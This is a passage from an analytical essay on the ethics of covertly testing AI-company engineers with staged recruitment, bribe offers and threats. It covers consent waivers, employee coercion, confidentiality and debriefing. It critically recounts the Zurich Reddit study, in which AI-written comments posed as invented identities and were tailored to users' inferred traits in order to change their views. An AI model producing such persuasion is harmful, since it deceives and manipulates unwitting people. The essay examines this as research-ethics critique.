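The Common Rule allows a waiver of consent only if the research "could not practicably be carried out" without the waiver. According to a 2008 letter from HHS's advisory committee, SACHRP, the research itself must be impracticable, not just the process of getting consent. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) gives its researchers the same interpretation, and expects a thorough justification from anyone collecting new data, because they could normally ask people first. An employer would need such a justification, since it can reach all its engineers in minutes.

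SACHRP suggested that a board consider whether asking for consent might make the results invalid, either by revealing the purpose or by leaving an unrepresentative sample. The board should also consider whether asking might cause harm, for example by distressing families whom researchers would have to trace. SACHRP also suggested that researchers should have a good reason for not using people who can consent, and that convenience, cost and speed should not settle the matter by themselves.

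A company might give any of these reasons for not asking its engineers:

| Reason | Does it show that the research is impracticable? |
|---|---|
| An engineer who knows that a message is a test will simply report it | Yes, if the company hides only which message it is |
| Engineers would tell one another when a test began | Yes, for hiding the date, but not for hiding that tests happen |
| Collecting agreements would take two months | No, because this is a matter of speed |
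| The company would have to pay for more approaches if staff expected them | No, because this is a matter of cost |
| Many engineers would refuse | Only if the remaining engineers would give a misleading answer |

The last reason is the hardest to judge. The engineers most likely to sell secrets might also be the most likely to refuse, so a test of everyone else would make the company look safer than it is. But if a board waived consent just because people were likely to refuse, researchers could get waivers most easily for the studies that people most object to. The board should at least want evidence that refusals would bias the result.

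Testing volunteers is often a realistic alternative. The company could probably find out which kind of training works by comparing groups of engineers who have agreed to take part. But testing volunteers from another department can't show whether the dozen people who can copy the company's weights would report someone posing as a consultant.

A board can also choose between waiving consent completely and altering it. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) lets a board that alters consent leave out specific items, such as the study's purpose, but not the general requirements. One of these is to give people the information a reasonable person would want when deciding whether to take part. A complete waiver removes that requirement too. Read literally, the rule may let researchers tell the engineer nothing under a waiver, but if they ask for partial consent, they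 can't leave out anything a reasonable engineer would want to know.

That is a problem for a misleading cover story, but less of one for a general warning that the employer may stage false approaches, because that is probably what a reasonable engineer would most want to know.

### Rights, welfare and people who would have refused

The blog post *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, from the internet research centre CAIDA, quotes a paper by Peter Finn and Markus Jakobsson, who helped to develop early phishing experiments. They argue that waiving consent does not violate a personal right, because nobody has a recognized absolute right to know the truth. This seems correct as a reading of the regulation, since waivers can't all be violations under a rule that permits them. But it shows only that waiving consent is sometimes compatible with people's rights.

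SACHRP asked boards to check in each case whether another law gives people a right to consent, whether they would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose, and whether they would expect the waiver to harm their welfare. In one of its examples, research on placentas without consent could adversely affect people's rights and welfare even if it injured nobody, because the placenta has special significance in some cultures. Similarly, an engineer could seriously object to a false friendship with a consultant even if it caused no practical loss.

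The company could estimate how many staff would object by describing its plan to former staff or engineers elsewhere. A few dozen interviews would be inexpensive and would not alert the people it wanted to test. SACHRP asked about the group in general, so the interviews would not need to reveal how any particular engineer felt.

Oregon State University has a stricter rule that deception is generally unacceptable if the board thinks the person might have declined had they known the study's true purpose. Taken literally, this would prohibit almost any deceptive study, because someone might decline any study. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* offers a more workable version, in which researchers set eligibility criteria that exclude people who might not take part if they knew the purpose. A company could not easily do this, because a screening questionnaire about loyalty tests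 would reveal that one was coming.

Even a lenient version of Oregon State's rule probably excludes Step 4, since few people would agree to let their employer secretly offer them a bribe.

The American Psychological Association's standard on deception rules out Step 5 because a threat could cause severe emotional distress, but the standard does not depend on whether the person would have refused. The association's standard on research without consent, 8.05, lets psychologists study factors related to job or organizational effectiveness if they expect no distress or harm, protect confidentiality and put nobody's employability at risk. A company that wanted to discipline or move engineers who failed the test could not meet this standard.

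The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* puts more weight on how people feel afterwards. As its 2021 edition is usually summarized, researchers may deceive people only when the deception is essential to the results, the study has strong scientific merit and there is a plan for dealing with harm. Under the code, the deception was inappropriate if people react with discomfort, anger or objections when they learn the truth. Hardly any large study could fully meet this standard, and the Indiana phishing experiment did not, but applying it makes researchers think about people's reactions before they start.

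### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used much the same three premises to defend a covert experiment on Reddit, but the people they had tested were not persuaded. The experiment ran between November 2024 and March 2025 in r/ChangeMyView, a forum of almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

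The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers used false accounts to publish AI-written replies to 1,061 posts. Some people later deleted their posts, leaving 478 to analyse. For some replies, an AI model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing. These personalized replies earned a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that changed someone's view, 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without the personal details and 3% for ordinary human comments.

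The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's volunteer moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025.

The researchers said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. Few critics denied that AI persuasion was worth studying. But the moderators, in a reply quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said that others had already studied the risk extensively and that nobody needed to experiment on people without their consent. They noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

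The researchers had a partial answer to this. Earlier experiments mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, and a downloaded discussion cannot show whether a real person would change their mind in reply to an AI. The researchers also said that revealing the AI's role would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true of labeling each comment, but it does not explain why they didn't approach the moderators, who say they gladly help researchers who ask first. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article argued that expecting people to say no is never an acceptable reason not to ask them.

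The researchers also do not seem to have needed to guess people's personal details. They could not have known in advance that doing so would make so little difference, but the general replies alone would have answered the main question. A board should ask whether each deceptive or intrusive part of a study is necessary, and so should an employer that wants its false consultant to use information about an engineer's family or finances.

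The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and the university called the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, saying that manipulating people in this way was not low-risk and had caused harm. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, argued more generally in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks, even low ones.

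The ethics committee's approval was weaker support for the study than it first seemed. Swissinfo reports that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that this advice was not legally binding and that the researchers decided not to publish. The lead researcher received a formal warning. In a reply reported in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers acknowledged the moderators' view that the study was an "unwelcome intrusion". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* says the committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate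 with online communities before experiments begin.

Ethics boards sometimes waive consent for covert experiments on social media. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, researchers corrected Twitter users and measured their responses without telling them about the experiment. A board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology granted a waiver because the experiment needed users to behave naturally and the risk was minimal. The researchers also argued that people are often mistaken about who runs a Twitter account. They did not debrief the users, so the absence of a scandal is weak evidence that those users would have approved.

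At Step 1, an engineer who receives one message from an invented firm is in roughly the same position as those Twitter users. By Step 3, a consultant with an invented life story has spent weeks gaining the engineer's trust, and the deception is closer to that of the Zurich accounts.

### Resnik and Finn's opt-out

David Resnik and Peter Finn defend phishing experiments and propose a way to give people some choice about taking part. As their proposal is usually described, researchers tell everyone about a coming study in vague terms, such as a study of how people use email, without mentioning phishing, and offer an easy way to opt out. Anyone who does nothing stays in the study, and the researchers explain the deception afterwards.

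Counting silence as agreement keeps more people in the study than asking each person to sign up. Resnik and Finn accept that nobody knows how much either method biases who takes part, and they suggest experiments to compare the two.

An AI company could announce a study of how its staff deal with outside professional contacts and give them two weeks to opt out. Engineers who object to any research at work could then avoid it. But those who stay in have agreed, at most, to a study of professional contacts. Because the announcement doesn't mention a false recruiter, the opt-out doesn't protect people who object only to being deceived.

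Offering an opt-out could make things worse. If someone complains, the company might treat an engineer's not opting out as consent, and a list of people who opted out of a security study could draw the security team's attention to them.

*Informed consent*, from the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, suggests other partial substitutes for consent when asking for it would itself increase the risk. Researchers can make information about the study public, let people opt out, or seek consent from groups that represent the participants. If a company told its staff that it sometimes stages false approaches, an opt-out would let them refuse the false approaches themselves, which may be what they object to.

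### Authorized deception

The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller have proposed a more honest form of consent, called authorized deception. Researchers tell people in advance that the study will mislead them, but not how, so anyone who objects can refuse to take part. The researchers also describe the risks truthfully and promise to explain everything afterwards.

Agreeing to take part in a study is different from agreeing to be deceived in it. Resnik and Finn point out that Milgram's volunteers had authorized their participation but not the deception. An engineer's employment contract has the same gap. It may permit the company to monitor email and check access logs, but a general agreement to follow security policy does not plainly cover being deceived by someone who works for the employer and poses as a client.

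The reader who criticized the Zurich researchers applied a similar idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok. A government can't ask citizens to approve a secret war plan without revealing it, but it can ask them whether war plans should be secret. The researchers could likewise have asked the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, though the reader expected most of them to refuse.

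Oregon State offers sample wording for telling participants that a consent form leaves out some information about the research question for scientific reasons. That would be too weak for an engineer, because it doesn't disclose that people will lie to them. An adequate notice might say that at some point in the next 12 months, people using false identities may contact the engineer and ask about work, that the experience could be unpleasant, and that the company will explain it afterwards. Even with such a notice, employees may not be able to consent freely, because their employer also decides who gets promoted.

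The engineers would also need to know roughly how far the test might go, because agreeing that strangers may lie about who they are does not mean agreeing to threats against their families.

Specific agreement could help with Step 4. A board can't waive or alter consent for research above minimal risk, but it can approve riskier research if people have given full consent. If the notice said that someone might offer to buy secrets, and left out only the date and the false name, a board might decide that the engineers had received all the information the rule requires. Some universities would still refuse. William & Mary, for example, forbids deception in any research above minimal risk. A more exact notice would also make the offer easier to recognize.

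### The exemption for benign interventions

The Common Rule gives authorized deception a legal form at 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), which exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements. In the text published by HHS (2020), the main conditions are:

- The subjects are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of information.
- The researchers collect the information through spoken or written responses, or by audiovisual recording.
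- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and is unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect.
- The researchers have no reason to think that the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- If the researchers deceive the subjects about the nature or purpose of the research, the subjects must have agreed to take part after learning that they would be unaware of it or misled about it.

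The researchers must also meet one of three privacy conditions. They can record the data so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, or show that disclosure would not expose the subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, employability, education or reputation. Otherwise, an IRB must carry out a limited review of the privacy safeguards. A study that keeps names can therefore still qualify, but a test that could get someone dismissed is hard to describe as harmless.

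In its advice on the exemption, SACHRP interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day (HHS, 2017). In one of its examples, a nursing home plays music every night for two weeks to patients who have agreed to it. The music is harmless, but the study does not qualify because it goes on too long. A test in which a false client spends a month commissioning a report would be ineligible for the same reason.

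In another example, which is closer to Step 4, students agree to a study of online dating after researchers say they are withholding some of its goals and methods. A member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, then rejects each student. SACHRP thought that many students would feel shame, embarrassment and humiliation, both during the study and at the debriefing, so the exemption would not apply even though the students had authorized the deception. Learning that you tried to sell your employer's secrets would usually be worse than a staged rejection.

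If the engineer has given advance agreement, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | Brief? | Harmless and unlikely to embarrass or offend? | Could it be "benign"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: contact | Yes, if the messages all come on one day | Usually | Probably |
| 2: harmless paid work | Only if the task takes an hour or two | Mostly, though some engineers would resent the wasted work | Only in a very short form |
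| 3: request for non-public information | Yes for one message, but not after weeks of contact | Perhaps for a trivial detail, but not for a serious secret | Rarely |
| 4: offer to buy secrets | Possibly | No | No |
| 5: threat | Possibly | No | No |

Some universities add their own conditions. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) requires that the hidden information be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part, that researchers not mislead people about anything substantially upsetting, and that the deception not prevent researchers from disclosing risks. A short Step 1 could meet these conditions.

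The exemption's limits on data collection could also be a problem. An engineer's email reply is a written response, but a log showing that the engineer had copied a protected file might fall outside the exemption. SACHRP thought that fitness-tracker readings fell outside it because a device had recorded them.

If the company announced the tests without collecting signatures, the announcement would be useful notice but weak evidence that staff had agreed. SACHRP said that people may count as having agreed if they know that researchers are collecting data and voluntarily complete a computer task. But those people can walk away from the task, and an engineer who reads an announcement and comes to work the next morning has not made a comparable choice.

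### Does a warning spoil the result?

Laboratory studies suggest that authorized deception, in which people take part after being warned that they may be misled, often does not change a study's results. In 2010 Alison Martin and Joel Katz tested the placebo effect, in which people feel less pain because they believe that an inert treatment is a painkiller. Telling some participants in advance that the researchers would mislead them about part of the study did not reduce the effect. A 1986 study by Richard Wiener and Patricia Erker is usually described as finding that a warning about possible misinformation did not change how people assigned responsibility for an event.

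Telling people everything about a study has a different effect from giving them a general warning. In a 1973 experiment, Jerome Resnick and Thomas Schwartz rewarded people with approval for using certain words, which normally makes people use those words more often. People who knew exactly what the researchers were trying to do did not respond in the usual way. This difference supports giving a general warning rather than a full explanation, though the experiments were small and studied very different kinds of behaviour.

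Laboratory participants also know they are in a study, so a warning about deception tells them relatively little that is new, whereas a busy engineer has no such reason to be on guard. Better evidence comes from doctors who had agreed to receive simulated patients without knowing when the patients would come.

In 2003 and 2004, researchers sent 18 actors on 298 visits to 152 primary care doctors in three US cities. The actors described depression or difficulty adjusting to a stressful event, and some asked for an antidepressant. Within two weeks of each visit, the doctor filled in a form that asked whether they had suspected a patient of being an actor. The detection rate was 5% if the researchers counted only unambiguous cases and 23.6% if they counted any suspicion. Doctors correctly identified the actor before or during the visit in 12.8% of cases.

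The doctors seldom thought their suspicions had affected their behaviour. But those who were very suspicious referred the actors to mental health specialists more often, so detection may have changed some decisions. Researchers can ask people afterwards whether they suspected anything, and check whether the results change when they leave out the cases where people did.

Even so, in roughly seven of every eight visits the doctor did not identify the actor. That weakens any claim that people can't be tested covertly at work once they have agreed to it. A company asking for a complete waiver would have to explain why engineers would be so much better than doctors at spotting a test.

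At Step 4, a warning could probably give the test away. Doctors see many patients with low mood, so an actor with the same complaint does not stand out. But an engineer at a leading AI company, who gets plenty of messages from recruiters, presumably gets very few offers to buy the weights. If the company has announced that it stages false approaches, an engineer who receives such an offer may well first think that the security team sent it. A warning does the least damage at Step 1, which is also the easiest step to justify, because one more message from a consultancy would look ordinary.

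Warnings can also change how people behave even when they don't recognize a test, as the reminders about keys did at Twente. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* reports a larger field experiment at a Dutch ministry, which sent its staff false phishing emails. Beforehand, some staff received information about phishing, some received a practice attack, and some received both. The experiment is usually described as finding that information and practice each substantially reduced the share of staff who gave away their passwords, and that combining them worked no better.

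Greater caution would spoil the result for a researcher who wants to know how unprepared people behave, but it may itself improve an employer's security. An engineer tempted by a real buyer would have to consider that the buyer might be working for the company, and one who is only puzzled by a consultancy's approach might check with a colleague before answering.

Announcing the tests also carries two risks. Engineers may become less willing to talk to real collaborators, or may mistake a real spy's approach for a test and not report it. The company can reduce the second risk by asking staff to report every suspicious approach and by thanking them in the same way whether or not it was a test. It would still need to check whether reports of real approaches rise or fall after the announcement.

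The warning also matters less to the measurement if the company intends to keep it in place. Engineers who are told every year that false approaches may happen will still have that warning in mind when a real spy writes to them, so the company needs to measure how they behave when warned.

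## What would protect staff from their own employer?

The best protection is to keep refusals to take part and individual results away from anyone who can affect an engineer's pay, promotion or job. Agreement in advance makes deception easier to defend, but it means much less when the boss asks for it. Before the test begins, the company also needs to decide what will happen to an engineer who accepts an offer to buy secrets, because an acceptance will look far more conclusive than it is.

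### Why research rules treat employees with care

Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". Researchers must also tell people that they can refuse or stop without penalty. Section 46.111 requires additional safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to such pressure.

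The rule's examples of vulnerable people are children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. A well-paid engineer is none of these, but *Ethical Inclusion of Health Care Workers in Covid‐19 Research* (Lynch, Lundin and Meagher, 2021) points out that the list is not exhaustive. Boards often add employees to it. Even staff with a lot of independence in their work may fear that refusing will hurt their careers, or hope that agreeing will help.

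According to HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs*, an employee's choice may be less free if they merely believe that it could affect an appraisal or a promotion, even if nobody has threatened them. Employees also tend to defer to their employers as authority figures.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the main international statement of ethics for medical research. If a potential participant depends on the researcher in some way, it requires a qualified person outside that relationship to ask for consent. This safeguard would work just as well for a security test, though the declaration doesn't cover those.

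The US Defense Department has stricter rules, since its researchers may want to study people who are used to obeying orders. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* sets out the department's requirements as amended in July 2025. Superiors may not influence their subordinates to take part, and may not be present when researchers recruit them or ask for their consent. If the research poses more than minimal risk and researchers recruit people in a group, the board must appoint an ombudsperson, an impartial advocate who monitors the recruitment. Consent documents must also mention any risk of losing a security clearance or privileged access, and an engineer with access to a model's weights could face a similar loss.

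The same manual excludes activities done only to assess compliance, such as monitoring whether people protect classified information. So the department could probably check its own staff's security without any of these protections, much as a private company can.

These rules mostly govern how someone asks for consent. In a covert test at Step 1, nobody asks, so the employer's power over the engineer matters mainly afterwards, when the employer sees the result. If the company does ask staff to agree in advance, the engineer needs protection both when asked and when the employer sees the result.

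### Refusing a loyalty test

An engineer who declines to let their employer test whether they would sell secrets may look as if they have something to hide, whereas declining to join a study of back pain would not reflect on their loyalty. They might dislike being lied to, or have relatives abroad and be frightened by the idea of someone posing as a spy. Explaining either reason to a manager could make things worse. If 11 people on a team of 12 agree to the test, the last will feel pressure to join even if everyone is polite about it.

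A refusal is also poor evidence of disloyalty, because a real spy would have every reason to agree and avoid attention.

The usual remedy is to keep managers from learning who refused. Lynch and colleagues recommend inviting all eligible staff through a general notice and keeping supervisors and close colleagues out of recruitment. Northeastern University's *Research involving employees, colleagues, and/or subordinates* (2025) allows a third party to recruit people and collect the data, so that participants' coworkers don't learn who took part. David Resnik, in *Employees as Research Participants*, says that joining, refusing or withdrawing should not affect hiring, promotion or appraisals. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* suggests having an independent support person check that junior staff really want to take part.

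An AI company could have an outside body ask every engineer with access to the weights whether they consent to simulated recruitment tests, and keep their answers confidential. The outside body would then test only some of those who agreed, at unpredictable times. If an engineer never received a false approach, nobody at the company could tell whether they had refused or had not been selected yet.

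A confidential right to refuse lets disloyal engineers avoid the test. A company that can't accept this should admit that it isn't asking for consent. It would then have to keep to what a board might allow without consent, which is roughly Step 1. Pressing staff to sign would be worse than not asking, because the company could cite their signatures if anyone complained.

### A clause in the employment contract

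A company might prefer to put a clause in every new contract in which the employee agrees to security tests, including deceptive ones, but this would not count as consent under the research rules.

HHS has considered a similar arrangement at universities, where students sign up to a "subject pool" and researchers later pick people from it. In HHS's view, these students have not legally consented to any particular study, because nobody has told them enough about it. They must still be free to decline each project without penalty. A new engineer who signs a general clause knows even less than these students, and may receive the false approach four years later. HHS suggests that researchers go over the information again if a long time has passed since someone agreed.

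The Common Rule recognizes one open-ended kind of agreement, called broad consent. It covers only the storage and later research use of identifiable information and biological samples, so a company could not use it to authorize a future deception. The rule also forbids language in consent documents that appears to waive people's legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence, which a company's lawyers might well want to include.

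The clause has some merit, because a sought-after engineer with three job offers can turn down the contract and go elsewhere, which is more freedom than an existing employee has when a manager hands them a form to sign. But this argument is weaker if every leading developer adopts the same clause, and it does not apply to engineers whose visas depend on their jobs. Even someone who signed freely could not later refuse a particular test without breaking the contract.

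### Who should hold the results

Researchers who study employees often keep individual data from the employer. In *A Brief Workplace Training Program to Support Help-Seeking for Mental Ill-Health*, the plan for an Australian trial, managers and personnel staff send out the invitations but cannot see the data, and the workplace cannot tell who took part. *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness* reports a study of Irish public health staff led by one of their senior colleagues. A researcher from outside the organisation handled all contact with participants and was the only person who saw the interview transcripts. The senior colleague received anonymised, combined results.

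Such promises can fail for administrative reasons. Aunger, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Research governance in England needs improvements to ensure participant and site confidentiality*, describe problems they met in studies of National Health Service staff. Some hospitals required a local investigator to know who was taking part, which makes sense for patients who may need treatment but not for staff talking about bullying. Senior leaders who had to approve a study could learn its topic and what kinds of staff the researchers wanted. Staff who suspect this may censor themselves. The evidence comes from the researchers' own experience rather than a survey, but the problem is plausible. Reforms in March 2026 removed the need for a local investigator in most staff-only studies.

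In a recruitment test, the security team might also be able to identify engineers who did not report the false consultant. At Step 1, the company wants engineers to report him to the security team, and they will do so under their own names. If the team also knows who received a false approach, it can compare the two sets of names. The outside body therefore has to choose the engineers and keep the list. The security team can pass it every report it receives of a suspicious approach, and the outside body can count how many of the people it tested made one.

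The company would receive only totals, but in a team of 12 even a total could put everyone under suspicion. The outside body could combine results from several AI companies, or wait until it has tested enough people over a few years. If it can do neither, it shouldn't report a figure for that team.

The outside body also needs to be able to refuse requests from the company that pays it. Its contract should set a date for destroying the list that links names to results, and should forbid the company from asking for names. In the United States, researchers can sometimes get a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health. The certificate generally lets them withhold names even from a court, but it is meant mainly for health-related research, so a security test might not qualify.

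### What an acceptance proves

Step 4 is the hardest case for confidentiality, because an engineer who agrees to sell the weights appears to have shown that they are dangerous. How much the acceptance really proves depends on how rare such people are. Suppose a company tests 10,000 staff, and one in 1,000 would truly sell secrets. The test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they give the following result:

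| | Would truly sell secrets | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the false offer | 8 | 200 | 208 |
| Do not accept it | 2 | 9,790 | 9,792 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only eight of the 208 people who accept, about 4%, would really sell secrets. The test misjudges a small share of loyal people, but there are so many loyal people that those it misjudges outnumber the eight by 25 to one.

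The other 200 accepted but would not go through with a real sale, perhaps because they meant to report the buyer or had guessed that it was a test. The 2% assumption is not especially pessimistic, since 5% of students agreed to even the least successful offer in the burglary experiment.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used the same reasoning to assess lie-detector tests of staff at US nuclear laboratories. Its example assumed 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to flag only 39 loyal employees, eight spies would pass. The council concluded that the laboratories should not rely on the polygraph for screening. It added that any agency that still used the test should treat a bad result only as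 a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

A supporter of simulated recruitment could object that comparing it to a polygraph is unfair, because a polygraph records things like heart rate, which can go up when an honest person is nervous, whereas an engineer who accepts a bribe has done something. The difference is real, and the company could increase it by counting only engineers who actually tried to hand over a protected file, which fewer loyal people would do. But with one real seller per 1,000 staff, the test would have to flag fewer than one in 1,250 of the others for most of the people it flagged to be real sellers. Nobody knows whether any staged offer is that accurate, and finding out would require knowing which engineers would sell to a real spy.

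The same test does no better on a small team. If 12 engineers have access to the weights, it has about a one in five chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. The chance that at least one of them would sell the weights is about 1%.

Similar arithmetic applies to staff who refuse to be tested. If half of the disloyal staff and a tenth of the loyal staff refused, about 199 of every 200 people who refused would still be loyal.

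Passing the test also proves little. Two of the 10 real sellers in the example turn the offer down, perhaps because the price was wrong or they already had a buyer. The National Research Council worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much would relax other precautions, and a company could make the same mistake with engineers who passed.

### What to do about someone who accepts

One option is full immunity, where the outside body tells nobody who accepted, whatever they did. This removes the risk to the engineer's career, which was one of the main reasons Step 4 exceeded minimal risk, although the fear and guilt remain. But the outside body would have to stay silent about an engineer who had tried to sell the weights and could try again the next day with a real buyer. Many people would find that intolerable, as would the company if it found out.

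A company that grants staff immunity can still reduce the risk of theft, because it can act on the total number of engineers who accepted the simulated offer. If some did, it can require two people to approve any copying of the weights. This rule guards against the engineers who accepted, people who would sell the weights but whom the test missed, and anyone hired later.

A second option is to refer serious cases to an independent person, such as an outside lawyer who works for neither the company's management nor the testers. The threshold should be an action such as trying to send a protected file, because an engineer could agree to a meeting for many innocent reasons. The independent person would hear the engineer's side and look for other evidence before anyone at the company learned the name. This fits the council's advice about polygraphs. In the invented example, though, the independent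 person would investigate 25 innocent people for every real seller, and suspending even one engineer's access for a few weeks could reveal who was under investigation.

The third option is to announce a limit on confidentiality in advance. The Common Rule allows such limits, since it requires researchers to describe the extent, "if any", to which they will keep identifiable records confidential. Consent forms commonly warn that researchers will report child abuse or a serious threat to someone's life. An engineer could likewise agree to be tested after reading that the outside body will keep everything confidential unless the engineer tries to hand over protected material.

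The comparison with child abuse is imperfect because a researcher who reports abuse has discovered an existing harm, while the testers created the occasion for the engineer's offence. The usual limits fit better if the engineer mentions an earlier sale of files to someone else. That would be a real danger that the testers did not create, and they should report it under any of the three options.

If a company insists on Step 4, combining an announced limit with an independent person seems the best choice. Staff would know the risk before they agreed, the threshold would protect those who only talked, and nobody would lose a job because of the test alone. However, such a specific notice makes the false offer easier to recognize. If the company won't publish the limit for that reason, it should give full immunity or leave Step 4 out. Promising confidentiality and then reporting someone would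 be the worst choice, because engineers would then have no reason to believe any promise from the security team.

### Who gets tested

Following the Belmont principle of justice, the Common Rule requires researchers to select subjects equitably, taking into account the research's purpose and setting. Lynch and colleagues apply this requirement to employees by asking whether there is a scientific reason to choose them or whether they are just convenient.

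Choosing people by their access to the weights passes this test. Those are the people a real spy would need, so testing anyone else would reveal less about the danger. They also benefit if the results lead to better training or a simpler way to report strangers, though most of the benefit goes to the company and the public. The Energy Department's polygraph programme is a rough precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the department cut the number of employees subject to screening from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. One issue for Congress was whether the new programme covered an appropriate number of people in only the most sensitive positions.

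A company that selects staff for tests by their access has to include everyone with that access, including executives and system administrators. Testing junior engineers but excusing the head of research, who may be able to copy more, would be unfair. An outside body could draw names at random from the full list, so that being chosen would imply nothing about the person, and limit how often each person is tested. If the company already suspects an engineer, it should open an investigation rather than disguise it as a random test.

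Even if a foreign intelligence service prefers to approach people with family in its own country, that would not justify selecting engineers to test first by national origin, because it shows only that they are more likely to receive an approach, not that they are more likely to accept it. The company could instead offer every employee confidential help if anyone puts pressure on them or their relatives.

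Testing only that group would also produce misleading evidence against it. Suppose 100 of a company's 500 engineers were born in the country concerned, all 500 are loyal, and the test wrongly flags 2% of people. If the company tests only the 100, it can expect to flag about two, all from the group it already suspected. A manager could easily take this as proof that the suspicion was right. If the company tested all 500, it could expect to flag about ten, eight of them born elsewhere.

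The engineers in that group might also be harder to judge fairly. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups can react to a polygraph in ways that look deceptive. Something similar could happen at Step 1, where such an engineer might delay reporting a foreign consultant for fear of becoming a suspect.

Leaving these engineers out to spare them the fright would still sort staff by origin, and colleagues might notice who never gets tested. If a step is too frightening for some of the people with access, it is fairer to drop it for everyone.

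## What can debriefing repair?

Debriefing can usually correct a false belief about what happened. It is less reliable at removing distress, and it can't give people back the choice of whether to take part. An engineer may accept within minutes that the consultant was working for the employer, yet still feel frightened or ashamed a week later.

### What the rules require

The last of the Common Rule's five conditions for waiving consent requires researchers to give people additional pertinent information afterwards "whenever appropriate". The phrase leaves boards some discretion, but probably not much in a case like this one. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Waivers of Consent*, the condition is meant to require debriefing after deception. The university's board may consider whether researchers exposed someone to a situation intended to provoke a response, and whether that situation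 would ordinarily have occurred. A staged approach from a false consultancy is intended to provoke a response and would not ordinarily have occurred.

The regulation sets no deadline and does not mention distress. Under the American Psychological Association's standard, psychologists should preferably explain the deception when the person's part in the study ends, and must do so by the time they finish collecting data. Northern Illinois University tells its researchers to explain at least what the study was really about, what they led people to believe, and why they thought the deception was necessary. They must also offer people the chance to withdraw their data.

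In 1976 the psychologist David Holmes divided debriefing into "dehoaxing", which means correcting the false beliefs the researchers created, and "desensitizing", which means easing people's distress about how they behaved. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) quotes a longer list from Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller, which also includes explaining to the people deceived why the deception was justified and letting them withdraw their data.

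The word "debriefing" could cause confusion at a company because of its military history. Miketta (2018) explains in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* that the British military first used it for the interrogation of Royal Air Force pilots returning from missions in the Second World War. In research, the researchers owe participants an explanation, but an engineer whose security team calls them to a "debriefing" might reasonably expect to be questioned, and the team might be tempted to question them.

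### Correcting the false belief

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) showed that people can go on believing something about themselves after learning that researchers made it up. In two experiments, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their actual performance, then explained that these results had been assigned at random in advance. The false results still affected how the students rated their own ability. A fuller "process" debriefing, which also explained how false impressions survive, generally removed this effect.

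In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing also held on to their first impressions of the student's ability. A manager who hears that an engineer failed a staged approach might also keep thinking less of the engineer after someone explains how little the result proves. It is safer never to give the manager the engineer's name.

Corrections seem to work better when they are specific. In *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021), students watched a video of a thief stealing a wallet, and some then answered questions implying that he had taken a camera. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some of them still gave the false answer. In a second study, a debriefing that named and described each false detail eliminated the effect.

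*Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that correction can work. The researchers falsely told 123 people that they had once got lost in a shopping centre at age five, and some came to remember it. A full debriefing by video call retracted false memories without any special techniques.

The engineer should get a full list of what was false, including the firm, the consultant's name, the client and anything the consultant said about colleagues. A statement that "some information was misleading" would leave the engineer guessing which parts were false.

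The engineer also has to believe the debriefing. Holmes warned that people who have just learned of one deception may suspect that the debriefing is another. An engineer has better grounds for this suspicion than a student, because a real spy could also claim that the approach was a test. The explanation should be given in person, and the engineer should be able to confirm it by calling a company number they already know.

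### Easing the distress

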